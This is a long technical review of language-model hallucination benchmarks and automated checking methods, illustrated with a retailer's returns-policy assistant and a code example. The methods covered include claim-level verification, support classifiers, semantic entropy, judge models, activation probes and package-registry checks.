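| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

These results date from February 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models, but the effect of search is still informative. Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5, although with search that model did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law.

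For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the failure rate among claims whose source existed.

| Research questions (%) | Source does not exist as cited | Source does not support the claim | Unsupported, where the source exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 24 |
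| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 49 |

Search nearly eliminated invented sources, but about half of GPT-5.2's citations of real sources failed to support what it wrote. A company that checks only whether each link works would miss most of these errors. Fan and colleagues offer a partial explanation. GPT cited papers more often than Claude did, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from search results. Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages, so its advantage may come partly from choosing sources it could read.

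A claim that fails HalluHard's check may still be true, because another source might support it. A 30% failure rate therefore does not mean that 30% of the claims are false. It is also not directly comparable to a 9% error rate on SimpleQA, which measures something different.

Small differences between models also call for caution, such as the 2.6-point gap in law between Claude Opus 4.5 with search and GPT-5.2 with search. Two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims from ten research answers, a small sample from one subject. The checker matched their agreed verdict on whether the source existed for 97.0% of claims, and on whether it supported the claim for 87.9%. Sampling adds further uncertainty. To save money, the team checked at most 1,500 claims per subject in law, research and medicine, drawn from 100 conversations. If the claims were independent, a measured rate of 33%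 would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Errors tend to cluster within a conversation, so the real margin is wider. It would be about 9 points if the claims in each conversation were either all correct or all wrong.

Hallucinations clustered within conversations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, and in the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their earlier mistakes, which remain in the text the models receive. In programming, rates fell over the conversation, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function. A retailer whose customers ask follow-up questions should test whole conversations, because testing only single questions could give a rate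 that is too low or too high.

Extra reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in law was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues then tested abstention with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers, others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate on the obscure ones. A plausible reason is that the training text mentions an obscure painting often enough to suggest an answer but too rarely for the model to get it right. If the retailer tests its assistant only with questions about a lifetime guarantee that it never offered, the assistant may look more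 cautious than it is. Questions about the warranty on a discontinued kettle would be a harder test.

### Easy questions and small variations

The benchmarks above mostly use difficult questions, but Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic capabilities. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* gives an example in which the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in an image of a neon sign. The exam is meant to measure whether a model gets such tasks, and slight variations of them, right every time.

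Two models with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose each answers 95% of easy questions correctly, but one always fails on the same 5%, while the other has a 5% chance of failing on any question each time someone asks it. If a tester asks every question ten times, the first model gets 95% of the questions right on all ten attempts, and the second only about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power). The first model's failures are easy to find, and the developer can fix them or block those topics. A single run would miss most of the questions on which the second model sometimes fails. The Decoder notes this kind of variation in a deployed system, AI Overviews, which can give different answers to identical searches made seconds apart.

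Humanity's First Exam measures other kinds of error as well as hallucination. A wrong colour is a false statement presented as fact, but the cause may be poor vision or a counting mistake, and Fan and colleagues would exclude reasoning errors from their definition of hallucination. The cause makes little difference to a customer who receives the wrong answer, but it determines how a developer should fix the problem.

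LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) dates the announcement to 24 November and notes that it included no comparative scores for individual models, but Google says that frontier models have made significant progress on the test over six months. Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If Google adds them, the test will become harder in the same way as SimpleQA, and its scores will be a poorer measure of how often models fail on everyday questions in general.

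### Whether the rankings agree

Three models appear both in HalluHard and in the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, and the two tests rank them differently.

| Model | SimpleQA, correct answers | HalluHard without search, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 60.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was last by a wide margin on SimpleQA but level with Gemini 3 Pro on HalluHard, where the 1.9-point gap between them is too small to be meaningful. (GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8%, which would still put it third.) A likely explanation is that SimpleQA has fixed questions and rewards recall, while on HalluHard the model chooses which claims to make, so a cautious model can leave out details it would probably get wrong.

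HalluHard and AA-Omniscience also show opposite trends within the Claude family. On HalluHard, more capable models hallucinated less, with rates of 79.5% for Haiku 4.5, 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. On AA-Omniscience, later and more capable models had higher rates, with 36% for Opus 4.8, 48% for Fable 5 and 50% for Opus 5. The two sets of models come from different generations, so the comparison is loose. The trends are still compatible, because a model that knows more can get more claims right overall and also guess more often when it lacks an answer. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate measures only the guessing.

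Google's internal tests and AA-Omniscience rank the two Gemini 4 models in opposite orders. News' *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports Google's claim that Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in the internal tests. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon's hallucination rate is nearly three times Argon's. Google's tests are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the difference comes from the tasks, the total used to calculate the rate, or the choice of cases.

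Some apparent reversals are probably noise. On *HalluWorld*'s hard subset, OpenAI's older model o3 had a hallucination rate of 15.5%, lower than GPT-5.5's 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6's 17.8%. The subset consists of 12 groups of cases, chosen because at least five models had rates of 20% or more on them. A single model's rate ranged from 0% on some groups to more than 30% on others, so a mean about two points lower is weak evidence that o3 is better.

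A model family's ranking can also change quickly. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. A year later, a Claude model had the highest accuracy, and Gemini models had the two lowest hallucination rates.

### Choosing models from public scores

Public benchmarks are most useful for deciding which models to test. The retailer might start with benchmarks that test answers based on documents, because its assistant answers from documents, and then use AA-Omniscience to see how each model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. It could drop models that do badly on both and keep three or four. It shouldn't drop a model for trailing by two points, since a gap that small could come from the sample, the checker or the answer key.

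The chosen model's benchmark score can't replace a test of the retailer's assistant. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard was 60% without search and 30% with it, and the retailer's own search component and prompt could raise or lower the rate by a similar amount. The retailer also needs to know how often the assistant misstates a refund deadline to a customer, and no public benchmark contains its policies or its customers' questions. Most benchmarks give every error the same weight, but some errors would matter more to the retailer than others.

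The same applies when a provider releases a new version. A retailer that moved from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 because the overall score had improved would get a model that answers more often when it is unsure. This could lead to more wrong answers about refunds, depending on how often the search component found the right page. The retailer could find out only by running its own cases again.

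## Experiments on the checkers: how automated detection works and how often it is wrong

Rerunning a test for every new model version can produce thousands of answers. Few companies can grade them all by hand, so most leave much of the grading to automated checkers. These checkers make errors too, at a rate that depends on the method, the instructions and the kind of output.

To see how each method works, suppose a customer asks the policy assistant how to return a coat, and it replies: "You can return the coat within 30 days. Returns are free, and the warehouse takes them on Saturdays." The current policy allows 14 days, makes returns free and does not mention Saturdays. A good checker should accept the claim that returns are free and reject the other two.

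### Checking each claim separately

Many checkers follow FActScore, a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on biographies. A language model splits the answer into claims, a search component finds relevant passages in Wikipedia, and a model labels each claim as supported or not. The score is the share of claims that are supported. If the retailer's policy documents replaced Wikipedia, the coat answer would score one out of three.

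In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method to open-ended questions. Their checker, SAFE, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "The warehouse takes them on Saturdays" might become "The retailer's warehouse accepts returned items on Saturdays". SAFE then runs several Google searches and decides whether the results support the claim. It agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76, which means many of its apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels.

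A web search suits public facts, but it could find an old copy of the retailer's returns page and confirm the 30 days, so the retailer's checker should search only documents in force. HalluHard's checker opens the source an answer cites, which suits long answers with references.

Current tools of this kind differ in how they treat claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. One tool, DeepEval, rejects only contradictions, so it would accept the Saturday claim. This rule can produce misleading scores. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers that a model wrote from retrieved passages received faithfulness scores of 0.893 to 0.902. Answers written without any passages scored higher, at 0.978, because there was nothing for them to contradict.

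Splitting an answer into claims also raises the chance of a false alarm. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 916 answers contained 7,926 claims, or nearly nine each. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, an answer in which all nine claims are sound has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. A retailer that blocks every answer with a rejected claim therefore needs a checker that is very accurate on single claims.

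### Classifiers trained to judge support

A support classifier is a model, usually small, that developers train on pairs of passages and claims. For example, it receives a returns policy and the claim "You can return the coat within 30 days", and outputs the probability that the policy supports the claim. If the probability is below a cut-off, often 0.5, the classifier flags the claim. Some classifiers take a whole answer and mark the unsupported words.

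Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAGTruth*, a large set of examples for training and testing such classifiers. They gave each of six language models the same 2,965 tasks, each with source material: answering everyday questions, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. Two people marked every unsupported or contradicted passage in each of the 17,790 responses. True statements that were missing from the source counted as hallucinations, though the annotators could tag them separately. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on part of the set and compared it with other checkers on 450 tasks.

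| Checker | Precision (share of flags that were right) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo as judge | 37.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo as judge | 46.9% | 97.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 49.7% | 71.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 76.9% | 80.7% |

GPT-4-turbo caught nearly every hallucinated response, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. The smaller trained model was better overall at balancing detection against false alarms, but its results varied by task, and on summaries it missed 45% of the hallucinated responses.

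Newer training has not removed the false alarms. The Llama-2-13B detector in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the best of five training runs, flagged 916 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses, 740 of them correctly. The other 176 were false alarms. At most 1,960 of the test responses were clean, so the detector wrongly flagged at least 9% of the clean ones. At that rate, with the 4% hallucination rate in the retailer's earlier example, it would raise at least 86 false alarms per 1,000 answers and catch at most 40 errors.

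Support classifiers remain attractive because they are cheap to run. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost roughly 150 times as much as a classifier with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A retailer can afford to run such a classifier on every answer and save a more expensive check for the answers it flags.

A checker's accuracy depends as much on the subject of the text as on the checking method. LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labelled datasets, scores checkers by balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing gets 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 77.2%, with scores on the separate datasets ranging from 60.9% to 89.1%. The retailer can learn little from an average like this about how the same checker would do on returns policies.

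### Asking the same question several times

Sampling methods need no documents. They assume that a model making something up will make up different things on different attempts.

SelfCheckGPT, from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), compares an answer with other answers to the same question. Niu and colleagues generated three extra responses for each one they checked, and used GPT-3.5-turbo to check whether each sentence was consistent with them. If only the original answer to the coat question mentions Saturdays, the checker should flag the sentence that mentions them. In the RAGTruth test, this method missed 28% of hallucinated responses, and half of its flags were wrong.

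Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures the disagreement as a number. The tester samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "two weeks" and "14 days" form one group. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

(Another version weights the answers by the probability the model gave them.) Suppose the retailer asks ten times how long a customer has to return a coat. Six answers give 14 days, three give 30 days and one gives 28 days. The entropy is

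−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. The tester flags a question when its entropy exceeds a cut-off.

An answer can be wrong even when the entropy is 0. If the search component retrieves last year's policy every time, all ten answers will be "30 days", and the method will miss the error. The same happens when a model has learned a common misconception. Sampling detects errors that vary between attempts, but a release decision also has to account for errors that are repeated every time and would reach every affected customer.

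Researchers often measure such a method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound answer. AUROC is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect ranking. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), semantic entropy reached 0.70 to 0.83 on three sets of factual questions, with ten samples per question from two small open models. A method at this level is useful for deciding which answers a person should read first, but too weak to decide alone whether an answer is sound.

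### Judge models

A judge model receives the documents, the question and the answer, along with an instruction such as "Is the response supported by the context? Answer yes or no." It needs no training, can read long documents and can explain its verdict. For the coat answer, it should reply "no" and name the return period and the Saturday opening.

A judge model's verdicts depend heavily on its instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small open models answer 300 factual questions, and a person labelled the 900 answers as correct or hallucinated. Seven judge models then graded the same answers against short reference answers. One prompt set a faithfulness criterion, which counted any claim not in the reference as a hallucination. Another set a correctness criterion, which failed an answer only if it contradicted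 the reference or made a false specific claim. The table gives the judges' sensitivity and specificity against the human labels, calculated from the published error counts.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% / 24% | 88% / 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% / 49% | 84% / 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% / 83% | 86% / 89% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% / 57% | 35% / 95% |

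With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about three quarters of the correct answers, mainly because the answers included true details that the short reference lacked. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same prompt more loosely. Changing the criterion made the two judges' results similar. Adding detail to the prompt without changing the criterion had no detectable effect for GPT-5-mini, the judge used for that comparison. A support classifier given only the short references wrongly flagged 94% of the correct answers.

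Despite these results, the retailer can still use a faithfulness prompt. Its assistant is supposed to stay within the policy documents, and Valjakka and colleagues say that faithfulness is often the right target for such systems. But the judge needs the full documents to apply this criterion. If it is given only "14 days", it will flag an answer that correctly adds that returns are free. When only a short answer key is available, the judge should use the correctness criterion instead.

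Asking the checker a specific question can also improve detection. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model trained to give calibrated probabilities for its decisions. On RAGTruth tasks, its AUROC rose from 0.788 with a general question about whether something had gone wrong to 0.880 with a question about faithfulness to the source.

Judge models also have biases unrelated to the criterion. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described several in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). A judge that compares two answers may favor one because of its position, often the first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change. This problem matters less when the judge grades one answer at a time, as in most hallucination tests.

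The same study found that judges can prefer longer answers when they compare quality. In hallucination tests, judges can instead penalize longer answers. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral-7B, whose answers tended to be longer, and about two thirds of the correct answers from the other two models. A retailer that switches to a model that writes longer answers could therefore see its measured hallucination rate rise even if the new model is no less accurate.

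A judge may also miss more hallucinations in answers from its own model family, perhaps because models in a family have similar gaps in knowledge. Valjakka and colleagues' results are mixed. With the correctness prompt, Gemma-2-9B missed 33% of its own hallucinations, 28% of Llama-3-8B's and 40% of Mistral-7B's. Llama-3-8B missed 63% of its own, 51% of Gemma's and 76% of Mistral's. Neither judge missed its own hallucinations most often, but results from two small models can't rule out the bias in others, and the team does not treat them as evidence that self-grading is unbiased. Using a judge from another family is a simple precaution.

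Changing the judge can shift the scores even when the ranking stays the same. Qiu and colleagues used judges from two families to grade how well models located errors in text. The average scores were 0.37 with one and 0.32 with the other, although the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. Either judge would do for comparing models, but if a release gate requires a particular score, the retailer has to name the judge, its version and its prompt in the rule.

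### Reading a model's internal activations

While a language model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the output is false or unsupported. To build one for the policy assistant, the retailer would label several hundred past answers by whether they were false or unsupported, record the activations that produced them, and train the probe to predict the labels. The probe would then score the coat answer while the model was writing it, with little extra computation.

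Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained such a classifier on true and false sentences. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured only whether activations differed between true and false sentences, not whether the model intended to lie. *The Illusion of Progress* notes that trained probes need costly labels and often fail outside the subject they were trained on. For example, a probe trained on questions about returns might do badly on questions about warranties.

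Newer methods are meant to make the signals easier to interpret. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its comparisons on RAGTruth use only answers from the two Llama-2 models whose activations were accessible.

That restriction also applies to companies, because providers of hosted models usually do not give customers access to the models' activations. A retailer can therefore use a probe only if it runs an open model itself, and it would have to retrain the probe whenever it replaced that model.

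Some methods use the model's activations without training labels. EigenScore measures how widely the activations vary across several sampled answers, and LogDet analyses the activations from a single answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore's mean AUROC was 0.69 for one model and 0.66 for the other, both lower than semantic entropy's. LogDet's was 0.52 and 0.54, hardly better than chance.

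### When a bad metric makes detectors look good

Some of these methods looked much better in earlier studies. *The Illusion of Progress* attributes part of that success to the use of ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that researchers originally used to assess summaries. Researchers needed labels for thousands of answers to test a detector, and many produced them by comparing each answer with a short reference. If the overlap fell below a cut-off such as 0.3, they labelled the answer a hallucination.

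ROUGE-L, a common version of the measure, can pass a wrong answer and reject a correct one. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, then combines the sequence's share of the answer with its share of the reference. Suppose the reference is "14 days". The wrong answer "30 days" shares one of its two words with the reference and scores 0.5, which is above the 0.3 threshold, so it passes. A correct answer that contains "14 days" among *n* words scores 4/(*n* + 2), which falls below 0.3 once the answer has 12 words. "You can return the coat within 14 days of the delivery date" therefore counts as a hallucination.

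If longer answers are more often labelled as hallucinations, any detector whose score rises with length will seem to predict the labels well. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for one model and 0.89 for the other. Repeating the sentences of each answer adds no new errors, but it raised the measured AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

The study then relabelled the answers with GPT-4o-mini as judge. On one set of questions, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds its own text, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31%, though the study reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. The AUROC of semantic entropy barely changed on average for one of the two models and fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for the other.

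Incorrect answers did tend to be longer under the new labels, so length still helped identify them. When the models received example answers to follow, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 for one model and 0.71 for the other, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A detector is not worth much extra computation unless it clearly outperforms answer length.

The new labels have weaknesses too. When people checked 200 answers, 74% of those the judge had flagged were wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE had flagged. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither figure is representative of ordinary answers. The study also counts refusals as hallucinations, which would be a mistake when testing an assistant that should sometimes decline to answer.

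### How current models score on harder tests

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests checkers on summaries chosen to be difficult. It uses summaries by ten language models and includes only articles for which popular checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. People with experience in the field labelled 660 summaries. The best checker, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and HHEM-2.1, a version of the classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard, had 56%. These figures don't measure everyday accuracy, because the selection removed articles on which the checkers agreed.

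*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports much higher scores on FaithBench with its FaithJudge method: 79.5% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. GPT-4o had scored 56.3% in the original test, so most of its gain probably came from the human-labelled examples in FaithJudge's prompt, though the two tests also used slightly different sets of articles. The retailer could try the same approach, but would first have to label examples from its own documents. A majority vote of three models scored 80.7%, less than o3-mini-high alone.

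HaluCheck, a benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, covers newer models and a wider range of output. It has about 42,000 pairs of sound and hallucinated examples in English and Chinese. For the text part, language models altered names, numbers and other details in encyclopaedia passages and factual answers. For the agent part, they altered one step of a real trajectory and adjusted the later steps to fit. Fourteen models checked balanced samples. A correct verdict earned one point and "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model could score 50% by always giving the same verdict.

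| Accuracy (%) | English text | Chinese text | English agent runs | Chinese agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 84.4 | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 77.6 | 72.1 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 63.1 | 72.4 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 68.6 | 65.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 49.9 |

Most models scored between 50% and 70% on text. Companies have since released stronger models, so the best scores may now be higher. The text part also provides no source documents, so models have to rely on memory. Web search improved the results of the five Qwen models tested with it. Checking an answer against a supplied document, such as a returns policy, is easier than checking a fact from memory, such as a musician's birthplace.

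GPT-5-mini's accuracy on English text was 65.3%, lower than GPT-5.4's, but it answered "uncertain" in 56% of cases. When it gave a definite verdict, it was right about 84% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4. A retailer with enough reviewers might prefer GPT-5-mini and have them check its uncertain cases.

Finding the exact error was harder than detecting that one existed. On a measure that combines precision and sensitivity for the marked words, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% on English text and GPT-5.4 scored 43%. If a checker flags the coat answer, a reviewer may therefore still have to check all three claims.

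Accuracy was lower on the agent runs, especially in Chinese, where most models scored close to 50%. Across models, sensitivity on agent runs was roughly 80%. A checker with that sensitivity and 50% accuracy on a balanced set must also flag about 80% of the sound runs, so its flags don't help separate bad runs from sound ones. The models caught planted misreadings of tool results more often (84%) than invented premises in the agent's plans (73%). Some of the low accuracy may come from flaws in the test. People who inspected a sample of the Chinese agent runs judged only 84% of the planted changes valid, compared with 92% in English and about 98% for text in both languages.

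### Planted and natural errors

Researchers can label planted errors with little work, because they know what they changed. Natural errors are rarer, and a person has to find each one. But a planted error may have features that make it easy to detect.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much easier planted hallucinations can be to detect than natural ones. A small classifier trained on HaluEval, whose hallucinations come from a model instructed to produce them, reached an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 99.6%. The same kind of classifier scored only 66% to 69% on sets of natural hallucinations. In a plot of the examples, the planted errors were separate from the sound answers, while the natural ones were mixed in with them. Chen and colleagues add that planted labels can also be wrong, since a model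 may fail to hallucinate when instructed to, and a supposedly sound answer may contain a natural error.

This should make readers cautious about new detectors tested only on artificial sets. *LatentAudit* (2026), which monitors a model's activations while it answers, creates hallucinated examples by replacing the retrieved passages with contradictory ones. These examples make up half of each test set. The test resembles a case where the search component returns an outdated policy, but not one where the model receives the correct policy and adds Saturday opening to it.

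Planted errors can still help to rank models. Qiu and colleagues compared 14 models' accuracy on HaluCheck with their accuracy on natural hallucinations. The correlation was 0.95 for English text and 0.87 for Chinese text. For English agent runs it was 0.17, too low to distinguish from chance with so few models, although the correlation for sensitivity was 0.87. The most accurate model on HaluCheck's agent part is therefore not necessarily the best at checking real runs. Training on planted errors improved two Qwen models on HaluCheck itself but made them worse on other sets of English text and agent runs.

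### How often people agree

Every score so far depends on reference labels, and the people who provide these labels sometimes disagree. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two annotators reached 0.81 on 300 of Valjakka and colleagues' short answers, and the annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* reached 0.80. On RAGTruth, two people agreed on whether to flag a response 91.8% of the time. If each of them flagged 43% of responses, the share flagged in the finished set, they would agree on 51% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.83. They agreed on which words were wrong less often, 78.8% of the time.

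Agreement falls further when the cases are subtle. Bao and colleagues used labels for clear hallucinations, "benign" additions that readers would accept, and "questionable" cases. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which has a similar scale to kappa), was 0.75 for summaries that were either fully consistent or clearly hallucinated, but 0.58 when the questionable cases formed a separate group. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. Before that, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

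The best judges now come close to human agreement on some short answers. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa against the human labels was 0.78 for answers by Llama-3-8B, but 0.62 for those by Mistral-7B. A test cannot show that a checker is more accurate than the labels it is scored against. *Just Ask Jev* describes an answer that added a death toll missing from its source. The label marked the answer as sound, so a checker that caught the error would have been scored as wrong.

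When the retailer's staff disagree about how to label an answer, the labeling rule is often unclear. They may differ on whether "returns are quick and easy" is a factual claim, or whether a correct statement that doesn't appear in the documents is an error. Before the retailer scores any checker, two people should label the same answers independently, and the retailer should settle their disagreements and write down the rule.

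### Choosing and validating a checker

The policy assistant answers from documents, so a support classifier could screen every answer, and a judge model with the full policy in its prompt could examine the flagged ones. Errors the classifier misses would never reach the judge, so the judge should also check a random sample of unflagged answers. For short answers with a reference key, a judge with a correctness criterion works better than word overlap. Long answers about public facts need each claim checked with a search. Sampling is most useful for choosing which answers people should read when no reference exists. Probes suit companies that run their own models and need a fast first check.

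The retailer should use a registry lookup or a payment log instead of a language model wherever either can show whether an output is correct. Given the agent results on HaluCheck, it should not let a judge model alone approve an agent's run.

Published accuracy is only a reason to try a checker. The retailer should validate it on real answers from its own assistant, labelled by people who haven't seen the checker's verdicts. The sample needs enough hallucinations to measure sensitivity. If it contains 40 and the checker catches 32, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%. At a hallucination rate of 4%, finding 40 takes about 1,000 labelled answers. Reviewers can save work by labelling all the flagged answers and only a weighted random sample of the rest.

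Many checkers produce a score, so the retailer also has to choose a cut-off. *InterpDetect* (2025) tries a range of cut-offs for two commercial tools, RAGAS and TruLens, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. If a tester chooses the cut-off and measures accuracy on the same answers, the measured accuracy will tend to be too high. When Valjakka and colleagues chose the cut-off for ROUGE-L on separate answers, ROUGE-L's kappa for one model fell from 0.40 to 0.35. A checker can also rank answers well but classify them poorly at a particular cut-off. On one small set in *Just Ask Jev*, the AUROC was 0.976, but the F1 score at a cut-off of 0.5 was 0.522. The retailer should choose the cut-off on one part of its labelled answers and measure sensitivity and specificity on the rest. It can then use these two figures to correct the measured hallucination rate.

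The retailer should also look at the errors by type. A checker with 80% sensitivity overall might catch every invented opening time but miss half of the wrong refund deadlines. Natural examples of the most serious errors may be scarce, so the retailer can plant some, for instance by changing 14 days to 30 in correct answers. A checker that misses these planted errors is unsuitable, but one that catches them still needs testing on natural errors. The retailer should label a fresh sample of answers whenever the assistant's model, the judge or the judge's prompt changes.

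## Checking generated code against registries and by running it

Code allows firmer checks than prose because it refers to packages and functions that a program can look up. A checker can establish, without a judge model, whether a package is in the public registry and whether a given version of it includes a particular function. For example, the Python package pandas had `DataFrame.append` in version 1.5 but not in version 2.0.

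However, code that uses only real packages and functions can still do the wrong thing, and checking a registry won't reveal this. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), a manual analysis of generated code, found that hallucinations often conflicted with what the user had asked for.

### From parsing to tests

Suppose the retailer asks a coding assistant for a Python program that works out the last day on which each customer can return an order. The assistant writes:

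```python
import pandas as pd

orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv", parse_dates=["delivered"])
orders["last_day"] = orders["delivered"] + pd.Timedelta(days=30)
```

Everything this program refers to exists, but the current policy allows 14 days. A tester can run seven checks on the program, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

Parsing converts the generated code into a syntax tree, and fails if, for example, a bracket is missing. Later checks use the tree to list the program's imports and function calls.

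The tester then resolves the imports, which means working out whether each imported module comes from the language's standard library, the retailer's own project or an external package. A module and its package can have different names. For instance, code that imports `yaml` needs the package PyYAML. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *We Have a Package for You!* that a code snippet alone doesn't establish which packages it requires.

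A registry lookup checks the names of external packages. Python's main public registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. The checker has to query the registry for the language of the code, because 8.7% of the nonexistent Python packages that Spracklen and colleagues collected were real JavaScript packages. *PackMonitor* (2026), which proposes monitoring package names while a model generates them, also counts names from the wrong registry as hallucinations. If a query times out, the checker should record the name as unknown, not as invented. The retailer also needs a list of its private packages.

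The tester next installs the exact version of the package that the project uses and compares each call with the function's signature, the list of parameters that the function accepts. The function `read_csv` has a parameter called `skip_blank_lines`, so this check would reject a call with `skip_empty_lines`. Some functions, including `Timedelta`, accept any named parameter and check the names internally, so their signatures don't show which names are valid.

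Type checking looks for incompatible values, such as a number added to a piece of text, without running the program. It works well only if the code and its packages declare their types.

Running generated code catches errors only in the lines that execute. If a program calls an invented function only for orders from abroad, a test with only domestic orders will miss it. Because generated code may delete files or install something harmful, the tester should run it in an isolated environment.

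The retailer's program passes all these checks. To find the error, the tester needs a test that compares the program's result with the correct one. If a parcel arrives on 1 March, the last return day should be 15 March, but the program gives 31 March. Someone should write this test from the policy itself, because if the assistant writes both the test and the program, both may use 30 days.

### How often models invent packages

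The study by Spracklen and colleagues is the usual baseline for package hallucination. They collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code generated with 16 models from 2023–24. About half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. A language model wrote the others from descriptions of widely downloaded packages.

Spracklen and colleagues obtained package names in three ways. They extracted names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages were needed, first giving it the code it had written and then giving it the original task. They then compared all the names with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

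The models that Spracklen and colleagues tested named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those mentions were hallucinations. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. Spracklen and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, because someone may already have registered some of the invented names.

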